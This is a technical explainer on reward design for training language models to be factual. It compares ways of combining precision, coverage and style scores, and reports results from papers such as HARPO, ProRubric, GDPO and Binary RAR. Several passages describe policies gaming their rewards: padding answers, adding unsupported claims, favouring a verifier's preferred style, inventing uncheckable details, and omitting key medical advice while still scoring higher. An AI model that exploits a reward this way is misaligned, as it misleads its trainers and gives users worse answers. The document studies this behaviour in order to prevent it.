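| Answers get longer again, but unsupported claims rise too | Adding claims without regard to accuracy | A detail score that counts only supported claims, with enough weight on precision |
| Coverage and length rise while precision and the win rate fall | Including anything that might meet a criterion | Precision for each sentence or claim, covering both accuracy and necessity |
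| Nearly every answer in a group gets the same relevance score | Meeting a standard too low, or missing one too high, to separate good answers from bad | A graded relevance score, or comparison with a better-matched answer |
| Factual scores improve while creative writing or other tasks get worse | Becoming cautious where caution doesn't help | Coverage and an overall quality score, with grounding applied only where facts matter |

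## Combining several scores into one training signal

A trainer with separate scores for precision, coverage or style must choose a rule for combining them into one reward. The rule determines how much a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another.

### Five rules and three answers

The table applies five common rules to factual precision *P* and coverage *C*, which both run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Reward | Main weakness |
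|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w_P P + w_C C$ | A gain on one score can make up for a loss on the other. |
| Gate | $(P + C)/2$ if $P = 1$, otherwise $P/2$ | Coverage earns nothing until an answer is free of errors, and one wrong verdict can remove the whole bonus. |
| Minimum | $\min(P, C)$ | Improving the higher score earns nothing. |
| Harmonic mean | $2PC/(P + C)$ | Trades are still possible when neither score is very low. |
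| Grouped criteria | 1 if every criterion in the group holds, otherwise 0 | Near misses earn nothing, so many answers tie at 0. |

The table compares three invented answers to the same question. The cautious answer makes only true claims but covers 40% of the points it should. The middling answer is 70% accurate and covers 60% of the points. The exhaustive answer covers every point, but half its claims are false. The sum uses equal weights, and the group requires both scores to be at least 0.6. The highest reward in each column is in bold.

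| Answer | *P* | *C* | Sum | Gate | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | **0.60** | 0.65 | **1** |
| Exhaustive | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.75** | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.67** | 0 |

The sum ranks the exhaustive answer first, despite its false claims. Giving precision more than about 55% of the weight would put the cautious answer first. But no weights would put the middling answer first, because it beats the exhaustive answer only if precision has more than 67% of the weight, and beats the cautious one only if precision has less than 40%. A trainer who wants balanced answers may therefore be unable to get them by adjusting the weights of a sum.

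The rules also differ in how much a small improvement raises the reward. Under the equal-weight sum, a point of precision always adds as much as a point of coverage. Under the harmonic mean, it adds (*C*/*P*)² times as much. For the exhaustive answer, that is four times as much, so the policy gains most by removing false claims. Under the minimum, only better precision would raise that answer's reward.

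### HARPO: paying for good writing only when nothing is hallucinated

A gate suits cases where one quality matters only if another is already in place. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, an October 2026 paper from Huawei, used one to make models more faithful to source documents without making them write worse. Their reward model marks any passage in an answer that the source does not support. If *h* is the marked share of the text and *W* is a score for writing quality, the reward is

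$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + W & \text{if nothing is marked} \\ -h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared this gate with a linear mix, which averages *W* and the hallucination reward (1 if nothing is marked, −*h* otherwise). With *W* between 0 and 1, both rules rank every unmarked answer above every marked one. They differ mainly in how they rank marked answers. Suppose one answer has 5% of its text marked but is well written (*W* = 1), while another has 2% marked and is badly written (*W* = 0). The linear mix gives them 0.475 and −0.01, so the policy learns to write well. The gate gives them −0.05 and −0.02, so the policy learns to hallucinate less.

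The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The hallucination rates are the share of responses with at least one hallucination, in summaries of 831 documents and in answers to 2,556 questions. The other columns are scores on the creative-writing and general prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Training | Hallucination, summaries | Hallucination, answers | Creative writing | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
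| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Linear mix | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Training on either reward alone worsened the quality that the other reward measures. HARPO kept most of the reduction in hallucinated summaries and still improved writing. It did much better than the linear mix on summaries and general prompts, and slightly worse on the other two measures.

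However, HARPO also changes the order of the training data. About 95% of the prompts are creative at the start of training, and this share gradually falls to 5% as prompts that test faithfulness replace them. The researchers trained the gated version with other orders too:

| Order of data, with the gate | Hallucination, summaries | Hallucination, answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative first (HARPO) | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% |
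| Random | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65% |
| Faithful first | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30% |

When the training data was in random order, the gate did no better than the linear mix on any of these three measures. Yu and colleagues say that the linear mix used the same training data, but they don't say whether it used the same order. The schedule probably explains HARPO's advantage on summaries if the linear mix's order was random, but the gate explains it if both used HARPO's schedule. The results show that order matters a great deal, since the policy did best at whatever it was trained on last.

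All these figures come from single runs, scored by the same reward model used in training. On a separate test with human labels, that model detected only 61% of the summaries that contained hallucinations. The true hallucination rates are therefore probably higher, and training may have taught the policy to make the kinds of error that the reward model misses. The experiment is decent evidence that one model can improve at both tasks, but weak evidence that a gate works better than a sum.

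### Criteria that must hold together

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the clinical policies described earlier gave less appropriate advice because their reward added up many criteria. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may add no more to such a reward than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," a policy trained on the sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians wrote for the case.

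The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *q_i* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w_k* is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which is a condition that voids the group, such as advice that delays urgent care.

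Suppose a rubric has two groups of three equally weighted criteria. In a sum, meeting any criterion adds 0.17. With grouping, it adds 0.5 if the other two criteria in its group are also met, and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets those two 90% and 20% of the time, independently of each other, meeting the third adds 0.09 on average. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 0.41. The policy therefore gains most by finishing a group it has nearly completed.

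The researchers tested these incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward, in points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the rewards by about 1 point, so changes of that size may be noise.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
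| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

If the scores are summed, a policy could leave out the key advice, mention an extra item and get a higher reward. It is easy to test for this by editing a response and comparing its reward before and after. A trainer who wants to reduce hallucination could also insert a plausible false claim. If this hardly lowers the reward, the reward needs changing before training starts.

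The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards, three times each. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the reward did not include.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
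| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% or changing the weights barely helped. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to incomplete rubrics, but here the criteria stayed the same, so the way a reward combines them must also matter.

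The all-or-nothing rule seems less important. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did asking the judge for one score after it had read the whole checklist. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns a fixed amount by itself. Using a single group of criteria also gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers, which leaves GRPO with no training signal from those sets.

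None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds the groups together, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers from the model trained on it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The effect also depends on the task, since training on the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative writing.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the sum but removed a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. All answers to a prompt face the same subset, which keeps their rewards comparable:

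$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here *s_k* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k*, and *m_k* is 1 if that criterion counts at this step. Throughout training, the researchers scored the policy with a stronger judge that was not used to compute the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
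|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have scored 67.5, compared with 57.4 for dropout late in training. Dropout is therefore mainly useful when a trainer cannot run a strong judge often enough to know when to stop.

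Dropout also works less well when several criteria measure the same thing. If three criteria are near-duplicates and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

### The harmonic mean and the minimum

The FORK reward from *Eat Your Precision* combines rubric coverage with the share of sentences that are both correct and needed. It uses a weighted harmonic mean:

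$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

With β = 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a larger β gives coverage more influence. Ryu, Kim and colleagues compared several values of β with a simple average, using the same medical questions and two scores.

| Combination | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% |
| Simple average | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| Harmonic mean, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
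| Harmonic mean, β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Harmonic mean, β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |

With the simple average, the policy mostly improved precision and neglected coverage. With the ordinary harmonic mean, it traded 2.1 points of precision for 6.3 points of coverage. The formula predicts this because a gain in the lower score, here coverage, raises the reward more. But a β as large as 2 pushed precision below the untrained model's, with coverage no higher than at β = 1.25.

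The harmonic mean also rewarded the policy for meeting the rubric's criteria for leaving out unwanted content. With β = 1.25, the policy satisfied 42.9% of these criteria, compared with 40.4% before training and 37.2% after training on coverage alone. It met almost as many of the criteria for including content as the coverage-only policy did.

One way to combine several scores is to use only the lowest as the reward. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do et al., 2024) does this with scores for a summary's coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. It also tests gradient projection, which calculates a separate update to the model for each score. When two updates conflict, this method removes the part of one that works against the other.

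The table shows the effect on news summaries written by BART-base, a small summarization model. The last column shows QuestEval scores, which the reward did not include. QuestEval generates questions from the summary and the article, and checks whether the questions from each text can be answered using the other.

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
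| Before reinforcement learning | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.594 |
| Minimum | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.894 | 0.734 | 0.555 |
| Gradient projection | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.750 | 0.556 |

Relevance, the weakest score, improved under both methods, but more under gradient projection. The drop in QuestEval is concerning because the same model produced the four scores in the reward and measured them afterwards. The drop may be partly because shorter summaries answer fewer questions about the article. QuestEval rose slightly on summaries of US legislation.

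Taking the minimum makes sense only if the scores share a scale. If good answers typically get 0.9 for precision but only 0.4 for coverage, coverage will almost always be the minimum, and the policy can add false claims without lowering its reward until precision falls below 0.4.

### How a score's spread sets its weight

Even in a plain sum, a score's influence on GRPO depends not just on its assigned weight but on how much it varies between the answers in a group. If precision varies by a few hundredths while relevance is either 0 or 1, relevance determines almost all of the training signal. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this bias towards high-variance scores and corrected it by rescaling each score.

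*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) describes a related problem. Suppose a group contains two answers scored on two qualities, and the first answer scores 0 on both. If the second scores 1 on only one quality, the totals are 0 and 1. If it scores 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, so the second answer gets an advantage of +1 in both cases, even though its lead is twice as large when it scores 1 on both qualities.

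GDPO normalizes each score within the group before adding them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here *r_{k,j}* is answer *j*'s score on quality *k*. The better answer now gets +1 if it wins on one quality and +2 if it wins on both. (The paper reports 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) GDPO then rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable and preserves the two-to-one ratio.

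In the next example, four answers differ slightly in precision, and two are irrelevant. Both methods weight the scores equally, and the GDPO figures are from before batch scaling.

| Answer | Precision | Relevance | Advantage, GRPO on the sum | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.94 | +0.34 |
| B | 0.85 | 0 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 1 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| D | 0.75 | 1 | +0.94 | −0.34 |

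Applying GRPO to the summed scores rewards the two relevant answers and gives precision almost no influence. GDPO gives the scores equal influence, so it encourages answer A, which is precise but irrelevant, and discourages answer D. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the trainer wants. If relevance is essential, it needs a larger weight or a gate.

Within a group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that score's spread on the current prompt, so a gain on one quality can still make up for a loss on another. It also doesn't separate every tie. Suppose two qualities have equal weights, and three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO provides no training signal. GDPO provides none either, because the two sets of normalized scores cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO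 helps.

They tested GDPO on tasks where a program can check the answer. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

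Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it distinguishes a total score of 1 from a total of 2, but scores that vary more still have more influence on training. Here the format score ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness score from −3 to 3, which may be why the model never learned the format.

In a test on maths problems, a small DeepSeek model received one reward for the right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On competition problems from AIME, it scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO therefore shortened the answers with little loss of accuracy, but did not improve accuracy over the untrained model.

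*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, provides evidence closer to factuality rewards. It scores the precision of each caption's claims, its coverage of a reference caption and the quality of its language. Language models produce all three as continuous scores. In the table, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, and CapArena measures overall preference.

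| Training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| GDPO, all three scores | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| GRPO on the sum, all three scores | 38.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| GDPO without precision | 41.2 | −13.8 | 163 |
| GDPO without coverage | 51.8 | −19.3 | 152 |
| GDPO without language quality | 53.4 | −51.0 | 375 |

With the same three scores, GDPO improved the captions and GRPO made them worse than before training. This comparison used equal weights, so GRPO might have done better with weights adjusted for each score's spread. Removing the precision score reduced accuracy the most, while removing the language quality score produced very long captions that the judge rated poorly.

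*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar result in image generation. Training on either a faithfulness checklist or a preference score alone made the other worse, but GDPO improved both.

### What normalization does to noisy scores

Dividing each score by its spread gives every score the same influence, even one whose differences are only noise. Suppose every answer in a group has nine true claims out of ten and is scored by the verifier from the earlier example, which rejects 15% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. The verifier's random mistakes alone give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.11. In a plain sum with a relevance score whose standard deviation is 0.5, this noise has less than a quarter of the influence of relevance, but under GDPO the two have equal influence.

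*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how training can collapse, analyses this effect for GRPO with a single reward. It proves that the error in each update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation quadruples this bound. GDPO applies GRPO's division by the standard deviation to each score separately, so a single score with little real variation can add noise to every update.

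GRPO on the sum has a similar problem when one score rises as another falls, as often happens with precision and coverage. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that the totals can then become almost equal. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 for precision and 0.50 for coverage, and another scores 0.70 and 0.71. The totals are 1.40 and 1.41, and GRPO turns this tiny difference into advantages of −1 and +1, while GDPO gives both answers an advantage of 0.

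That paper also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. A tiny constant prevents extreme values but does little about ordinary verifier noise, so a larger one would help more. With a constant of 0.1, a score whose standard deviation is 0.02 would have about a sixth of its usual influence under GDPO, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 would keep more than 80%.

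Adding more normalized scores can also weaken the most important one. If five scores have equal weights, factual accuracy gets only a fifth of the total weight. *What Broke & Why* describes four attempts to use variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler reward that gave credit for other qualities only when the answer was correct. In the first attempt, which normalized five scores separately, the signal for correctness became too weak. One of the other attempts was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not every failure is evidence against GDPO itself.

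### Choosing the weights

A trainer can avoid some of these problems by sampling answers to a few hundred prompts before training and measuring each score's standard deviation within groups. In a plain sum, a score's influence is roughly its weight multiplied by this number. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 and relevance one of 0.5, precision needs ten times the weight to have equal influence.

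Scoring the same answers twice shows how much of the spread in scores is noise. Suppose precision scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 within groups, and the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.05. Then 0.05²/0.06², or about 70%, of the variance is noise, and the trainer should improve the verifier before giving its score more weight. Repeated scoring cannot reveal errors that the verifier makes every time, so the trainer still needs some human labels.

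Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights automatically. They had a language model rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and found that rules with widely scattered ratings were worse at identifying the answer that people preferred. The correlation between a rule's accuracy and the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the scale, was −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives rule *k* the weight

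$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where *H_k* is the entropy and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly the formula penalizes it. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives the same rating 90% of the time and one other rating the rest of the time has an entropy of 0.33. With only these two rules, the weights would be 0.34 and 0.66.

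On the safety part of RewardBench, a reward model with ENCORE's weights chose the better answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests. The researchers did not train a policy with this reward model, so nobody knows whether ENCORE's weights also resist reward hacking.

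The formula is risky for factuality scores. A verifier that accepts every claim gives every answer the same rating, so its entropy is 0 and it gets the largest possible weight. ENCORE also relies on a pattern in human preferences, and people often overlook factual errors. A trainer should at least confirm that the pattern holds for labels based on evidence.

Sometimes no reasonable weight has the intended effect, because one score is much easier to raise than another. In their maths experiments with a larger DeepSeek model, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the reward for short answers from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but the share of answers over the length limit hardly changed. They then gave this reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this restriction, changing the weight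 also had a steady, predictable effect.

The same approach could make credit for style or detail depend on factual precision. But while a program can check a maths answer almost perfectly, a factuality verifier makes mistakes, and these carry over into the decision to give credit. The policy also has to be able to meet the precision threshold. If almost no answers are free of errors at the start of training, the threshold should start lower, such as at 80%, and the trainer can raise it as the policy improves.

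## Pass-or-fail rewards and credit for saying I don't know

An answer with nine true claims and one false one still earns most of a graded factuality score. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that policies exploit this partial credit. In October 2025 they proposed a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which is 0 if a verifier finds any contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. A trainer therefore has to decide whether pass-or-fail scoring works better than graded scoring, and how much credit to give a model for not answering.

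### Binary RAR against graded rewards

The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept those that called for checkable facts. They searched Google for each prompt in advance and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer, and Qwen3-32B uses them to give one verdict on the whole answer. This was two to four times faster than checking each claim.

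The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared Binary RAR with two other rewards: the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported, and an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the most factual of eight answers, and DPO on pairs of more and less factual answers.

In the table, long-form hallucination is the share of unsupported claims in biographies and in descriptions of other, often obscure subjects. Short-form hallucination is the share of wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompts for both included an instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length.

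| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| LLM judge as reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced hallucination most and hardly affected AlpacaEval scores. In biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5.

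Because Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, a policy could exploit it by inventing details too obscure to check. But the long-form tests required support for each claim, so the improvement there did not come just from inventing uncheckable details.

On short questions, the model mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. The published percentages imply these changes per 100 questions:

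| Test | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71 → 27 | 20 → 18 | 8 → 55 |
| GPQA | 50 → 28 | 49 → 44 | 1 → 28 |

The model avoided about 18 wrong answers for every correct one it lost on PopQA, and about five on GPQA, where it already got half the questions right. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

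### Why the VeriScore comparison favours Binary RAR

The main evidence against graded scores is the large drop in AlpacaEval under the VeriScore reward. But Chen, Asai and colleagues describe this reward as only the percentage of correct claims, with no term for relevance or detail. The policy trained with it wrote vague, safe statements and true but irrelevant ones, which a relevance term should discourage. In Meta's experiments, adding a relevance term turned a loss in overall preference into a gain.

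The choice of checkpoint also matters. The researchers planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a test of general ability. They stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, while most others ran for 2,000, but the model they reported had already lost 23% on AlpacaEval. An earlier checkpoint would probably have kept more of its writing quality and hallucinated somewhat more.

Binary RAR's advantage also varied between tests and models. Nearly all of its lead on long answers came from biographies, where 45.8% of claims were unsupported under Binary RAR and 51.7% under VeriScore. On the other long-form test, the figures were 29.2% and 29.5%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a larger lead in factuality, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points.

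The two rewards differ in more than the number of values they can take. VeriScore checks separate claims and penalizes those without support, while Binary RAR checks the whole answer and penalizes only contradictions. The researchers therefore tried three rewards in between:

- VeriScore turned into pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50%. The policy still responded to the scorer's preferences about style, and general quality fell.
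- The percentage of claims that nothing contradicted. The policy added true but less relevant statements, and AlpacaEval fell.
- A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier that Binary RAR uses. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier favoured.

The last of these is the best evidence for a pass-or-fail reward, because the verifier and documents stayed the same. The first suggests that a pass-or-fail reward is not enough on its own, although its 50% pass mark is very lenient. An answer can pass with half its claims unsupported, and a policy can reach the mark by padding its answers.

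### Why equal rewards can preserve style

The KL penalty helps to explain why a pass-or-fail reward might leave writing quality alone. Recall that the ideal policy π* multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales. For any two answers *a* and *b*, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

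If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds do not change. A graded score changes the odds whenever the two scores differ, even if they differ only because the verifier made a mistake. In this invented example, β is 0.02 and the verifier wrongly rejects one of 20 true claims in a detailed answer.

| Answer | Original probability | Pass-or-fail reward | Ideal probability | Graded reward | Ideal probability |
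|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, all true | 10% | 1 | 25% | 0.95 | 3% |
| Brief, all true | 30% | 1 | 75% | 1.00 | 97% |
| Contains errors | 60% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0% |

Both rewards eliminate the answer with errors. The pass-or-fail reward keeps the brief answer three times as likely as the detailed one, while the graded reward makes it about 37 times as likely.

This protection covers only answers that pass, and long answers pass less often. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. A policy that started out writing both kinds equally often would end up writing the short kind nearly three times as often as the long kind. The strict grounding rewards described earlier, which also scored whole answers as 1 or 0, made answers shorter and less complete.

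Training also only approximates the ideal policy. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 in a separate experiment, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval. At 0.003 it stayed informative. The formula predicts almost no difference between the two, since both values are small enough to give passing answers nearly all the probability. The penalty must therefore have mattered by slowing the policy's change during training or altering the path it took. The researchers also list 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so a trainer can't assume that one setting is safe for every model.

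Pass-or-fail rewards can also leave GRPO with little to learn from. If each answer in a group of eight has a 5% chance of passing, about two thirds of groups will contain no passing answer, and every advantage in those groups will be zero. Binary RAR works best when the policy can already write some answers without errors.

### A later comparison with a relevance term

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* compared Binary RAR with a graded reward that included both detail and relevance. The table shows VeriScore precision and F1, averaged over five tests of long answers.

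| Model | Precision: original | Graded | Binary RAR | F1: original | Graded | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

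The two rewards produced F1 scores within 0.7 points of each other for every model. This fits the view that the missing relevance term, not the use of a graded score, caused much of the earlier gap. But neither reward did much to reduce hallucination here. On biographies, Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's precision from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original study it raised precision from 23.8% to 54.2%. The Llama models improved on F1 mainly by making more supported claims, not by reducing the share of claims that were false.

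Both rewards were baselines in a paper proposing a different method, and they may have had less training or less careful tuning. If training barely changed the Qwen models, similar scores are weak evidence about which reward is better. The paper also did not repeat the AlpacaEval test, where Binary RAR had its clearest advantage. So far, only the original study has reported a large improvement from Binary RAR.

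### When answering pays

Whatever reward a trainer uses for factual questions, it implies a level of confidence above which answering is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*c*. A model that has probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) from answering. This is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

More generally, if the three outcomes earn *R*_correct, *R*_abstain and *R*_wrong, the threshold is

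$$p > \frac{R_{\mathrm{abstain}} - R_{\mathrm{wrong}}}{R_{\mathrm{correct}} - R_{\mathrm{wrong}}}$$

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Wrong answers cost 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Wrong answers cost 9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

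With GRPO, only the threshold distinguishes these rewards, because adding a constant to all three or doubling them doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as TruthRL's 1, 0 and −1.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the first row of the table to explain why hallucination persists. They argue that learning the patterns of language makes some errors likely from the start, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers mostly judge models by accuracy, and a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues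 examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the scoring deducts even 5% of a correct answer's credit for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

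Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is the same threshold formula solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Because no single level of caution suits every use, stating the target lets a model answer a casual quiz question freely and be more careful about a drug dose.

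Their proposal is for tests, but trainers can use the same rule as a reward. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user chooses a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above *t*.

### What keeps a Binary RAR model answering

Unlike ordinary accuracy, which never favours abstaining, Binary RAR never gives answering a higher expected reward than abstaining. Abstaining always earns 1, while answering earns 1 only if the verifier finds no error. Only the KL penalty and the decision to stop training keep the model from abstaining on everything.

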